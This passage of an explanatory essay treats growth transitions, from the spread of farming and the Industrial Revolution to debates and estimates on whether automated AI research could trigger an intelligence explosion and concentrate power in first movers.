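Matranga's alternative explanation is seasonality. Changes in the Earth's orbit made the difference between summer and winter unusually large shortly before farming began. In his model, a band can live on a hill that provides 1 + σ units of food in summer and 1 − σ in winter, or move in winter to a valley that provides 1 − σ + γ. A band that moves with the seasons cannot store food, but one that stays on the hill all year can store the summer surplus and eat 1 unit in each season. If γ is 0.2, nomads eat an average of 1.1 units a season. But once σ exceeds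 0.56, they have more than 1.56 in summer and less than 0.64 in winter, so the band prefers to settle. It accepts about 9% less food to avoid the lean season, which might be why the first farmers were shorter. Settled people with granaries are well placed to discover farming.

In one global dataset, places where the difference between summer and winter temperatures is 8°C larger took up farming about 1,000 years earlier. Settling down made farming easier to invent but did not guarantee it. The Natufians of the Middle East settled and stored food before they farmed, but peoples of the Pacific Northwest also settled and stored food, and they had not begun farming when Europeans arrived.

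An outside cause such as the change in climate best explains why nobody farmed earlier, but it cannot explain everything. The previous warm period, about 125,000 years ago, lasted over ten thousand years, and the people then living in Africa did not take up farming. They may have lacked knowledge that their descendants had by the end of the ice age. Differences in knowledge, population and suitable wild plants might also account for the 7,000 years between the first and last independent starts of farming. The change in climate seems to have removed an obstacle to farming, after which local conditions determined how long people took to start.

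The surge does not require increasing returns, whatever started it. If a new technique lets a square mile feed 20 people instead of one, the population grows quickly until it reaches the new limit, then returns to its earlier growth rate. Increasing returns would show up later, if the larger population found the next improvement sooner. Testing that would require comparing how fast foragers and established farmers raised the number of people their land could support. The population estimates for those millennia are too poor for that comparison, as Garfinkel's objections to Kremer's data show.

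### How fast farming crossed Europe

Farming reached Greece around 6500 BC and Britain around 4000 BC. In the early 1970s, the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza proposed that it spread as a *wave of advance*, which requires no planned migration. Farming families have many children, and some of the children start farms a short distance away, in any direction. Where the land is already full, these moves cancel out, but at the edge of the farmed area they carry farming forward.

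Write n for the density of farmers at a distance x along the direction of travel, a for their growth rate and D for their dispersal. Near the edge, land is plentiful, so density changes at the rate

a × n + D × n'',

where n'' is the curvature of the density profile (how quickly its slope changes with distance). The first term is births minus deaths, and the second is the net effect of people moving. Now suppose the front keeps its shape as it moves at a speed v, with density falling off ahead of it as e^(−k × x). Substituting this into the equation gives

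v = a/k + D × k.

The smallest value this can take, which occurs when k = √(a/D), is

v = 2 × √(a × D).

Farming that starts in a limited area settles down to this speed.

For farmers moving into empty land, the population growth rate a is about 2% a year. A common figure for the diffusion coefficient D is 15 km² a year, which means that with generations of 25 years, children typically set up home about 39 km from where their parents had. The speed of advance, 2√(aD), is then about 1.1 km a year.

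Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza had estimated from the dates of early farming sites that farming spread across Europe at about 1 km a year. In 2005, Ron Pinhasi, Joaquim Fort and Ammerman used 735 sites and got between 0.6 and 1.3 km a year. The model fits these estimates well, but the test is not demanding, because the formula gives speeds between 0.4 and 1.5 km a year for any a from 1% to 3% and D from 5 to 20. The formula also assumes that people move at every moment of their lives. Fort and Vicenç Méndez showed in 1999 that allowing for the time children take to grow up slows the front, in this example to about 0.9 km a year.

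The population growth rate is uncertain because most applications of the model take it from records of more recent preindustrial farmers who settled empty land. *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion* notes that fertility today tends to be lower at high latitudes, so rates from elsewhere might be misleading for Scandinavia. It instead estimates the rate from radiocarbon dates of early farming sites there.

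Even so, the speed of the front is evidence about growth. If farmers at the edge had multiplied by only 0.04% a year, the front would have moved 0.15 km a year and taken about 16,000 years to cover the roughly 2,500 km from Greece to Britain. Farming actually covered that distance in about 2,500 years. Either farmers at the edge multiplied much faster than the long-run average, or something else spread farming, such as foragers copying it or people making unusually long journeys. Farmers also moved faster along the Mediterranean coast, where they could travel by boat, and stopped for about a thousand years before reaching southern Scandinavia.

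### Why a spreading population slows down

Exponential growth at the edge does not make the whole farming population grow exponentially. Once the land behind the front is full, the population there stops growing, and the total can rise only as fast as the front adds land. If farming spreads in a circle from a single point, the farmed area after t years is

π × v² × t².

After t years, the area and the number of farmers both grow at a rate of 2/t per year, which is 2% after a century, 0.2% after a thousand years and 0.1% after two thousand. The yearly gain is proportional to the length of the front, and therefore to the square root of the area. This is the one-stock rule with e = −0.5, so the growth rate keeps falling.

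Including foragers in the population changes its early growth rate. Suppose a region of 10 million km² has 0.4 foragers per km² (about one per square mile), and farmers live at 20 times that density. If farming starts at one point and spreads 1.1 km a year, the total population grows as follows.

| Years since farming began | Farmed area (million km²) | Total population (million) | Growth per year |
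|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4.3 | 0.13% |
| 370 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 0.27% |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 33 | 0.18% |
| 1,600 | 9.7 | 78 | 0.12% |

Growth accelerates for nearly four centuries while farmers become a larger share of the population, then slows, and stops when the land runs out soon after year 1,600. The region ends up with 20 times as many people. The example has no increasing returns, since families at the edge multiply at the same 2% a year throughout. Yet someone with data for only the first four centuries would see superexponential growth and might expect it to continue.

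This makes world totals hard to interpret. Seven or more such circles, starting thousands of years apart and spreading over land of varying quality, could produce a fairly steady average growth rate even if no single region grew steadily.

### Whose descendants filled the land

Farming could have spread across Europe at the same speed without migration, if foragers had learned it from their neighbours. The dates of archaeological sites can't distinguish between migration and copying, but ancient DNA can show whether farmers moved.

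Iain Mathieson and colleagues showed in 2015 that Europe's first farmers were closely related to earlier farmers in north-western Anatolia, in present-day Turkey. In central Europe, less than a tenth of the early farmers' ancestry came from local foragers. Farmers took some fifty generations to spread there from Anatolia. If those at the front of the spread had drawn even 1% of their ancestry from local foragers in each generation, the foragers' share would have reached about 40%. For the share to stay below a tenth, the rate had to be about 0.2% per generation or less. Farmers and foragers must have lived near each other for long periods with little intermarriage.

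Farmers and foragers mixed more later. Mark Lipson and colleagues found in 2017 that the foragers' share of ancestry rose over the following two thousand years in Hungary, Germany and Spain, so some foragers had survived nearby and their descendants eventually joined farming communities. Replacement was more extreme in Britain. Selina Brace and colleagues reported in 2019 that foragers there contributed very little ancestry to the farmers who came after them. In the eastern Baltic, however, people took up pottery and other new habits with no sign of settlers from Anatolia.

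Iosif Lazaridis and colleagues found in 2016 that the first farmers of the southern Levant and the Zagros Mountains were genetically very different from each other, and that each group descended largely from earlier people of its own region. So within the Near East, either farming techniques passed between peoples or several peoples developed them independently. By contrast, farming spread into Europe mainly through one expanding population.

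In terms of the two-economy model, knowledge of farming was not secret on the European frontier, but few foragers used it. Starting a farm took seed, animals and a willingness to stay in one place. Farming would not have made foragers visibly better off, so families that judged it by how well people ate had little reason to switch, even though farming families left more descendants. Because the gains from farming went mostly into population growth, the groups that already farmed kept most of those gains.

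This did not give the inventors of farming a growing lead. In the wave of advance, the population grows only at the edge, so once the Fertile Crescent was full, further growth went to families on the frontier. Bocquet-Appel notes that farming villages typically expand by splitting, with some residents leaving to found a daughter village. The descendants of a band that discovered farming could inherit the knowledge, but after a few generations they lived in separate villages that competed for land.

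The farmers' advantage over foragers also did not protect them for long from other food producers. About 5,000 years ago, herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea began moving into Europe, and steppe ancestry replaced much of the earlier farmers' ancestry. In Britain, according to a 2018 study by Iñigo Olalde and colleagues, newcomers with steppe ancestry replaced about 90% of the gene pool within a few centuries.

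## The Industrial Revolution and who gained from it

Farming multiplied the number of people without making most of them richer. The Industrial Revolution, which historians usually date from about 1760, raised both population and incomes. It is also far better documented than the origin of farming. Economists can work from records of wages and rents, farm accounts and parish registers.

### A century of acceleration

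Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, gives these average growth rates.

| Period | Population per year | Output per person per year | Output per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1270s–1700 | 0.04% | 0.18% | 0.22% |
| of which 1650s–1700 | −0.04% | 0.82% | 0.78% |
| Britain, 1700–1750s | 0.30% | 0.19% | 0.49% |
| 1750s–1800s | 0.77% | 0.44% | 1.21% |
| 1800s–1850s | 1.34% | 0.74% | 2.08% |
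| 1850s–1870 | 1.54% | 0.58% | 2.12% |
| United Kingdom, 1870–1913 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.9% |

The output figure for the 1850s to 1870 is the sum of the other two columns, because the printed figure of 0.12% looks like a misprint.

British output growth quadrupled within about a century, and the doubling time of output fell from about 140 years to 33. Growth then stayed close to 2% a year until the First World War. It was therefore superexponential for a few generations and then roughly exponential, which is consistent with Hanson's growth modes. The evidence for the world as a whole is less clear. World output in 1820 was surprisingly high relative to Roodman's model, but AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports a "very crude" check in which the period falls almost exactly on the earlier trend.

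Output per person grew no faster in the early nineteenth century than it had in the late seventeenth, or in the half-century after the Black Death. But the population was shrinking in both earlier periods, which left more land and equipment for each survivor. In the nineteenth century, incomes rose while the population grew by more than 1% a year. Broadberry also stresses that Britain had fewer and milder years of falling income than its neighbours, so it kept more of what it gained.

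The change in how people worked was just as gradual. Farming employed 58% of English workers in 1522 and 39% in 1700. In Britain as a whole, it employed 37% in 1759 and 24% in 1841. Most of the move out of farming therefore came before the famous inventions. Output per industrial worker hardly rose during that early shift, but it grew by 0.6% a year in the late eighteenth century and by 1.2% a year in the first half of the nineteenth.

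### Better methods and less need for land

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) compares wages with population to estimate when English productivity began to rise. If production methods stay the same, each extra worker on the same land adds less, so wages fall as population grows. Plague roughly halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. By 1630 both were back almost exactly at their 1300 levels, which suggests that methods had not improved in between. After that, wages and population began to rise together.

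In its simplest form, their rule is

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population,

where α is the exponent of land. They estimate α from the Black Death, when population changed far too fast for technology to have caused it. With α at one half, for instance, halving the population would raise wages by 41%, and any larger rise would count as higher productivity. They find no productivity growth before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

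This relies on workers having earned what they added to output, which Bouscasse and colleagues call a strong assumption. The economic historian Gregory Clark, who combined wages with rents and returns on capital, found productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, though he called some of the swings in his series inexplicable. Broadberry reports a third calculation, which subtracts the growth of inputs from the growth of output. Productivity growth by this measure was about 0.5% a year in the late seventeenth century and 0.3–0.4% from then until the 1860s. The first and third calculations differ on whether productivity growth sped up after 1800. But in both, sustained improvement starts in the seventeenth century, and neither shows a jump big enough to account for a fourfold rise in output growth.

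Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of that rise to the falling importance of land. Before steam power, most energy came from draught animals, human muscle and firewood, all of which needed fields or forests. Coal supplied 11% of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, 61% in 1750 and 92% in 1850. Between 1750 and 1850, total energy use rose eightfold, while energy from sources other than coal rose by 62%.

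If capital keeps pace with population, output per person grows at

productivity growth − α × population growth.

Population grew by 1.34% a year in the early nineteenth century. At that rate, an α of one third lowers the growth of output per person by 0.45 percentage points a year, while an α of 0.1 lowers it by only 0.13. A fall in α from one third to 0.1 would therefore add 0.3 points a year with no change in productivity growth. The evidence that α fell is that rents rose only modestly after 1760 while labour and capital grew enormously. If Bouscasse and colleagues had held α constant, they would have found a much larger break in productivity around 1810.

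### Hansen and Prescott: a technology waiting to be worth using

In 2002 Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott published a model in which a falling need for land is the whole story. Their economy has two ways of producing the same good. The old way needs land and the new way does not. Leaving out capital, which the full model includes, we can write

old output = A × L^(2/3) × T^(1/3)

new output = B × M,

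where L and M are the numbers of workers using each method and T is land. Both A and B improve at steady rates that nothing in the economy affects. Suppose A improves by 0.1% a year and B by 1.5%.

At first everybody works the land. As A improves, the population grows until wages fall back to subsistence, so population and output grow by 0.3% a year and wages do not grow. Meanwhile B improves fifteen times as fast as A, but nobody uses the new method, because a worker using it would produce less than the going wage. If B starts at a twentieth of the wage, it takes 200 years to catch up, and until then its progress has no effect on output.

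Once B passes the wage, workers start to move. Those who stay on the land must earn at least B, so everyone's wage now rises by 1.5% a year. In this example, the number of workers on the land falls by about 4% a year, halving every 17 years. Growth speeds up for a few decades, then settles at the rate at which the new technology was already improving, plus any population growth.

Both methods have constant returns to scale. Doubling land and workers doubles the output of the old method, and doubling workers doubles the output of the new one. A larger or richer economy would not improve B any sooner. A growth transition can therefore happen without increasing returns or any feedback from output to technology.

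It gets this result by assuming that somebody kept improving the new method for centuries while nobody could earn a living from it, which is the part that most needs explaining. Basic science and the hobbies of the rich may fit that description, but steam engines and spinning machines mostly got better through use.

### Galor and Weil: a loop through population and schooling

In Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 model, technology comes from inside the economy. The model starts from Kremer's loop, in which population and technology speed each other up.

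The model adds a role for schooling. When technology changes quickly, what parents know goes out of date sooner, and educated children adapt better. Once progress is fast enough, parents find schooling worth paying for. Schooled workers then improve technology faster, which makes schooling more valuable. But schooling is expensive, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each. Population growth first rises with income and then falls, and incomes rise quickly because population growth no longer holds them down. Eventually, family size and schooling stabilise and growth becomes steady.

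This loop has increasing returns while it lasts, because a larger and better-educated population produces more and also improves its methods faster. Both models begin with stagnant wages and end with steady growth, so wages and output alone are weak evidence about which is right.

### What could tell the two models apart

England had about as many people in 1630 as in 1300, but productivity was flat after 1300 and grew after 1630. This counts against a feedback loop in which English population alone drove productivity growth. It is weaker evidence against a loop covering Europe, because by 1630 printing and trade let the English use ideas from many more people. Bouscasse and colleagues also cannot rule out that productivity was growing before 1500 at the very slow rate Kremer's figures imply.

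The Black Death is in principle a better test. Losing half the population should slow technological progress for generations in Galor and Weil's model, but not in Hansen and Prescott's, where technology improves regardless of population. But estimated productivity growth in England was zero before the plague, so there was no growth for the plague to slow.

In the accounts that Broadberry reports, more education per person added only 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per person between the 1690s and the 1830s, but 0.30 points between the 1830s and the 1860s. Schooling therefore did little to start the acceleration, though it may have helped sustain it. This timing fits the step in Galor and Weil's model where faster technological change makes parents want education for their children.

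The falling importance of land supports Hansen and Prescott's model, in which it directly causes growth to accelerate. The timing of the move off the farms does not support the model. In the model, workers leave farming because the new technology has overtaken the old, but in England most of those who left did so before that happened. On the whole, the model's account of *how* growth sped up fits the British data quite well. Its assumption that technology improves for reasons outside the model fits less well, and it conflicts with the leading explanation of why the acceleration began in Britain.

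### Why it began in Britain

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, although China had many more people and so more potential inventors. Robert Allen, as summarised by Broadberry, attributes this to Britain's unusual combination of high wages and cheap coal. London's growth drove up the price of firewood until coal from the north-east became worth shipping. Mining then expanded, and coal near the mines stayed cheap. Trade and demand from London kept wages high.

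These prices determined which machines were worth inventing. A hypothetical machine costs £40 a year before fuel, burns 30 tons of coal a year and replaces five workers. In a British town where workers earn £20 a year and coal costs £1 a ton, the machine saves £100 in wages and costs £70. In a French town where workers earn £12 and coal costs £2 a ton, it saves £60 and costs £100, so a mill owner would not buy one even if he knew everything about it. If engineers later cut its coal consumption to 8 tons, it costs £56 in France and is worth buying there too.

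So an innovation can stay local without being secret. Allen's argument also implies that Britain's lead was temporary, because every improvement that made the machines cheaper to run brought them closer to being profitable elsewhere.

Joel Mokyr puts more weight on knowledge. He describes an "Industrial Enlightenment" in which scientists, engineers and inventors across Europe used experiments to solve practical problems. In Britain they could also draw on many skilled craftsmen, trained through apprenticeship, and met them in bodies such as the Royal Society and the Lunar Society. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts considers the two explanations compatible. Allen's seems to explain the demand for machines and Mokyr's the ability to build them, and neither attributes Britain's lead to keeping its knowledge secret.

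### How fast others followed

Britain tried to keep some of its industrial technology secret by banning skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843, but these laws worked poorly. Samuel Slater, who had learned cotton spinning in an English mill, sailed to America in 1789 and had similar machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790.

Angus Maddison's estimates of shares of world output show who gained. The figures are approximate, and those before 1870 are rough, especially for China and India.

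| | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3% | 5% | 9% | 8% |
| Western Europe, including the UK | 22% | 23% | 33% | 33% |
| United States | 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 19% |
| Japan | 4% | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| China | 22% | 33% | 17% | 9% |
| India | 24% | 16% | 12% | 8% |

Britain's share tripled between 1700 and 1870 and then slipped. The eightfold rise that Davidson used as a precedent for the United States appears in these figures only if we start from 1500, when the share was about 1%. The threefold rise is a closer precedent for what industrial technology alone can do for one country.

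Britain's lead in industry was even shorter. In Broadberry's figures, American industrial workers already produced 54% more than British ones around 1870, and German industrial workers only 8% less. Britain still led both countries in output per worker across the whole economy, largely because half of American and German workers were in farming, compared with 22% of British workers. The United States passed Britain by 1910 and Germany between 1950 and 1973, mainly by moving people off farms and improving services.

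Japan started later and took about a century to catch up with Britain. By Maddison's figures, Japan's output per person was about a quarter of Britain's in 1870, shortly after its government set out to import Western technology, and nearly equal to Britain's in 1973.

Most of Asia and Africa did not catch up in that time. In 1820, output per person in western Europe was about twice that of Asia outside Japan. In 1913, it was more than five times as high. By Allen's reasoning, low wages and expensive fuel explain some of the delay. Colonial governments also rarely protected new industries from European competition, and many countries lacked the engineers, banks and schools that factories needed.

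Something besides access to machines also held some countries back. Clark found in 1987 that around 1910 one cotton worker in New England did as much work as nearly six in Greece, Japan, India or China, although mills in all five places could buy much the same equipment. Why the mills in those four countries got so much less from it remains disputed.

In 2010, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the delays in poor and rich countries had converged, but the gap in how intensively they used each technology had grown.

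The same delay leaves a country relatively poorer when the leader is growing faster. A country 45 years behind a leader whose output per person grows by 0.1% a year is only about 4% poorer. At 1.5% a year it has about half the leader's income, and at 10% a year about a seventieth. Industrial growth could therefore open a wide gap between nations even if techniques spread no more slowly than before.

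### Hanson's comparison of first movers

Hanson nevertheless argued in *History of Transition Inequality* (Overcoming Bias, 2008) that the first to enter each new growth mode gained less than those who led the previous one. All living people seem to descend from a few thousand individuals who had whatever made human brains special. Farming gave its pioneers a smaller advantage. He put invading farmers' share of the later population at 20–50% in Europe, Africa and Bali. For industry, he noted that western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and thought it unlikely that more than half of people today descend from them. He concluded that they had gained less than 2.5-fold in number of descendants, though half divided by 18% is closer to 2.8.

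The next day, in Overcoming Bias' *Outside View of Singularity*, he offered three possible reasons for the trend.

- **Timing.** Growth has sped up much more than human reproduction has. With generations of 25 years, output doubled once in about 9,000 generations under hunting and 36 under farming, and now doubles in less than one. If a head start lasts for a fixed number of doublings, the leaders have fewer generations in which to outbreed everyone else.
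- **Sharing.** Where groups cannot copy an innovation, it spreads only if its owners replace the others. People have become better at passing on ideas.
- **Interdependence.** Groups that need each other's goods find it harder to push each other aside. Britain gained little compared with the rest of western Europe, he argued, because western Europe industrialised as a unit, and that unit gained more compared with outsiders.

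He expected these trends to continue, so that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

The timing argument works only if gains are measured in descendants. If they are measured in output, a leader with a head start of one doubling produces twice as much as the follower, whether the doubling takes a thousand years or a month. Hanson himself said that the argument was sensitive to changes in generation times, which would be very short for software that can copy itself.

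Counting descendants also makes industry look more equal than it was. Early farmers used extra food to raise more children, so the count captures their gains. It misses much of what industrial families gained, because they had fewer children and lived better as their incomes rose. Hanson granted that western Europeans gained more in output than in descendants. In Maddison's figures, western Europe and the main countries its settlers took over produced about 18% of world output in 1500 and about 55% in 1913. By the historian Philip Hoffman's count, Europeans had conquered 84% of the world by then. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that what matters is inequality in power, not genes, and by that measure it is far from clear that industry gave its pioneers less than farming had.

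The ancient DNA evidence also complicates the trend, because it suggests that farmers replaced foragers in central Europe much more completely than Hanson assumed. That makes the drop from farming to industry steeper, but it brings farming closer to the human case and weakens his claim that locals survived by copying.

The importance of sharing and interdependence remains convincing. Readers of Overcoming Bias doubted that either would carry over to AI. One pointed out that a rival could work out how a plough or a loom worked by looking at it, whereas an owner can keep an AI's code on a private server. Another thought fear might delay adoption in some societies by a generation, which mattered little at the pace of industrial growth but might be decisive in a much faster economy.

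A 45-year lag in adopting new technology is three doublings for an economy that doubles every 15 years. If output doubled every month, as it might in Hanson's next growth mode, followers would have to adopt it within three months to keep the lag to three doublings.

Hanson replied to such arguments that people always find reasons why the latest case is exceptional. But the trend he wants them to trust is weak, because it rests on only four or so transitions, with different kinds of evidence for each. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho draws the opposite conclusion from history. He considers the devastation that colonialism brought to indigenous cultures the closest precedent for AI, and thinks that without countermeasures such as competition policy, the resulting inequality would be far greater than any so far.

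### Inventor, firm, country or continent

Who gained most also depends on whether we compare inventors, countries or groups of countries. Inventors did worst. William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators between 1948 and 2001 kept only about 2% of the value they created, and none of those who invented spinning machines gained power comparable to a state's. Britain tripled its share of world output and then lost ground, while the wider group of Western countries tripled its share from a much larger base and dominated the world for over a century.

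A commenter on Overcoming Bias turned this into three forecasts for AI companies. If the companies interact as individuals did during industrialisation, a few will get rich without dominating anyone. If they interact as countries did, the top companies might dominate the world together, with power balanced among them. One company would be likely to take over only if they are as separate as continents were. The important difference between these cases is how easily people, goods and techniques moved. They moved far more easily within western Europe than between Europe and China.

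### The 2011 debate

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this comparison at Jane Street. Yudkowsky argued that AI's first movers would gain a much larger share than earlier pioneers had, and Hanson argued that they would not. In a post quoted in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), Hanson gives the audience's vote as 45 to 40 for Yudkowsky beforehand and 33 to 32 for Hanson afterwards. He gave this shift little weight because he thought contrarians usually gain votes in such debates. Twenty fewer people also voted the second time, apparently because more were undecided, so the result is weak evidence about who was right.

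In *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Hanson argues from the pattern in his 2008 posts. He says Edinburgh gained something from being early in the Industrial Revolution and northern Europe gained much more, but they needed each other and others could copy them. Yudkowsky questions whether AI belongs in that comparison, because AI projects at the time wrote most of their own code and used little of each other's work. They remind him of species, whose members share genes only with each other, so he prefers the rise of humans as a precedent.

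Hanson thought this was true of prototypes but not of industries. The first carmakers could build cars without an industry around them, but a car industry needs suppliers, filling stations and repair shops, and carmakers have to make cars that work with them. He expected the same commercial pressure to produce common standards among AI systems. A widely used system would also improve faster because more people would be working on it.

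Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about secrecy. Yudkowsky said that companies either publish their research or keep it to themselves, and that he knew of no group of firms that traded secrets only with one another. Hanson answered that firms do something close to this by locating in Silicon Valley, where employees who change jobs carry secrets in both directions. Asked whether a team in a basement would release partial results, Yudkowsky said, to laughter, that his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish. This kind of one-sided secrecy gives a leader the largest relative lead.

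Hanson conceded one route to a large local advantage, *whole-brain emulation*, which means scanning a human brain and running a model of it on a computer. The model would be useless until it was right, and then it could do whatever the person could. If computing were already cheap when a team first got a model right, that team could run many fast copies before anyone else had one. Hanson thought computing would more likely still be expensive then. But the example shows that his historical pattern would break if a technology had a sharp threshold after which the leader could expand faster than others could copy the technology.

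A commenter in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* raised another exception: a government that already has a large share of the world's researchers and can keep secrets. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon four years after the United States, a short lag by industrial standards, but the commenter thought four years could be long enough for an intelligence explosion to run its course in one country.

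## Returns and leads in AI research

In earlier growth transitions, feedback worked through harvests, births and schooling, and took generations. In AI research it can take months, because a better AI system can start work on its successor almost at once. Researchers can partly measure how strong this feedback is and how far followers trail the leader, but the data cover only a few years, and many of them come from AI companies.

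### A loop that runs on software alone

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips, and the research is on *software*, which here means algorithms, training methods and data. If the AI halves the computation that one AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who then look for the next improvement. Software is the only input that accumulates, so b is zero and the condition b + r > 1 becomes r > 1.

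If r is above 1, doubling cumulative research more than doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, so the next doubling of software efficiency takes less time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 19% longer if r is 0.8, 11% shorter if r is 1.2 and 28% shorter if r is 1.9.

The loop's initial pace matters as much as r. If efficiency is tripling each year when AI takes over the research, progress becomes ten times as fast after 4.9 years with an r of 1.2, or after 1.7 years with an r of 1.9. If efficiency is instead rising tenfold each year, the same speedup takes 2.3 or 0.8 years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives about a year and a half for values of r in this range. That calculation assumes that r does not fall and that no other bottleneck appears.

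### How researchers estimate r

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so estimates of r come from research done mostly by humans. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the extra effort is offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* measures effort by the number of human researchers and finds that AI software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which would put r above 1. Most of the estimates below come from Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025).

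| What the estimate covers | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 | |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | |
| Automatic problem solvers | 3.5 | |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Three subfields of AI research | 1.2 to 1.9 | |
| AI software, adjusted for new abilities and scarce computing power | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| AI software, from a separate review | | 0.5–2 |
| AI efficiency alone | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

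Most of the central estimates are above 1, but every range in the table includes values above and below 1. All the central estimates are much higher than the 0.32 measured for the American economy as a whole.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the growth rates behind such estimates, and these rates also differ widely. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, which tests what AI systems can do. The table below divides several of the published rates of efficiency growth by each of two assumed rates of growth in effort. *Pretraining* is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

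| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort triples each year | r if effort doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3-fold (pretraining, an earlier estimate) | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5-fold (all software) | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10-fold (all software) | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. A measure of effort should include researchers, chips for experiments and the AI systems that help with research, each weighted by its share of spending, but the companies do not publish those shares. Cunningham and colleagues settle on a tripling of both efficiency and effort, which makes r exactly 1.

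Even that may be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by its own coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Effort may therefore be growing much faster now than when others measured efficiency growth. An up-to-date r would need new figures for growth in both efficiency and effort, since dividing an old rate of efficiency growth by today's growth in effort would give too low a value.

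### Doing more tasks, or the same tasks more cheaply

All these estimates treat progress as a single number, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates it into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research an AI system produces with a given amount of computing on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

Efficiency gains alone eventually stop helping because the tasks that only humans can do limit total research. At the degree of substitution between tasks used in the paper, if humans must still do 20% of tasks, total research cannot exceed about 62 times what the humans would achieve alone, however many AI researchers there are. Capability gains raise this ceiling by letting AI do more of the tasks, and halving the human share to 10% raises it nearly sixfold. But capability gains alone also eventually stop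 helping, because they spread the same computing power over more tasks. An explosion requires r to be above 1 for both efficiency and capability. For capability, r is the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research doubles.

The central estimate for capability is 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. It comes mainly from METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon has doubled every four to seven months. The estimate for efficiency is only 1.07, and efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Growth exploded in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

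The 49% figure depends on the range assumed for inputs that nobody has measured well, and on the assumption that the remaining human tasks shrink at a predictable rate. The ranking of the two conditions looks more reliable. Because time horizons have risen so quickly, the most useful thing to learn next is how fast efficiency is improving at the leading companies.

### Experiments, coordination and waiting

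That model includes only the computing that runs the AI researchers. Testing their ideas also takes chips, because it usually means training an AI model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether more thinking can make up for scarce chips in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their main model it largely can, because researchers with little computing power can choose experiments more carefully and get more out of each one. In a second model, useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Thinking and computing are then useful only in nearly fixed proportions, so a thousand times as many AI researchers would achieve little without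 more chips. Whitfill and Wu had little data on wages or research computing.

What would decide between them is whether small experiments predict how large models behave. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and that AI might find better ways to do so. However, some improvements only work at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which

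capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 10,000 while T stays at 100 leaves capability at 10,000. On this rule, automated research could discover brilliant algorithms that nobody had enough chips to use. But developers may have found mostly algorithms that suit large scales because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for different ones.

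Only so many researchers can usefully work on something at once, too. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams that invent the same algorithm have produced only one idea, whereas two factories produce twice as many goods as one. Some steps also have to wait for the results of others, so no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

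Better tools for dividing and coordinating work raise this limit, so progress depends on how fast these tools improve. If they improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual condition on r still applies. If they improve more slowly but still faster than technology in general, growth explodes later than it otherwise would. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may lead to a faster but constant growth rate. Trammell thinks an explosion is still probable. But these cases cannot be distinguished using past growth rates, because the number of human researchers has rarely grown fast enough to reach the limit. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, and recording when extra agents start to duplicate one another's work.

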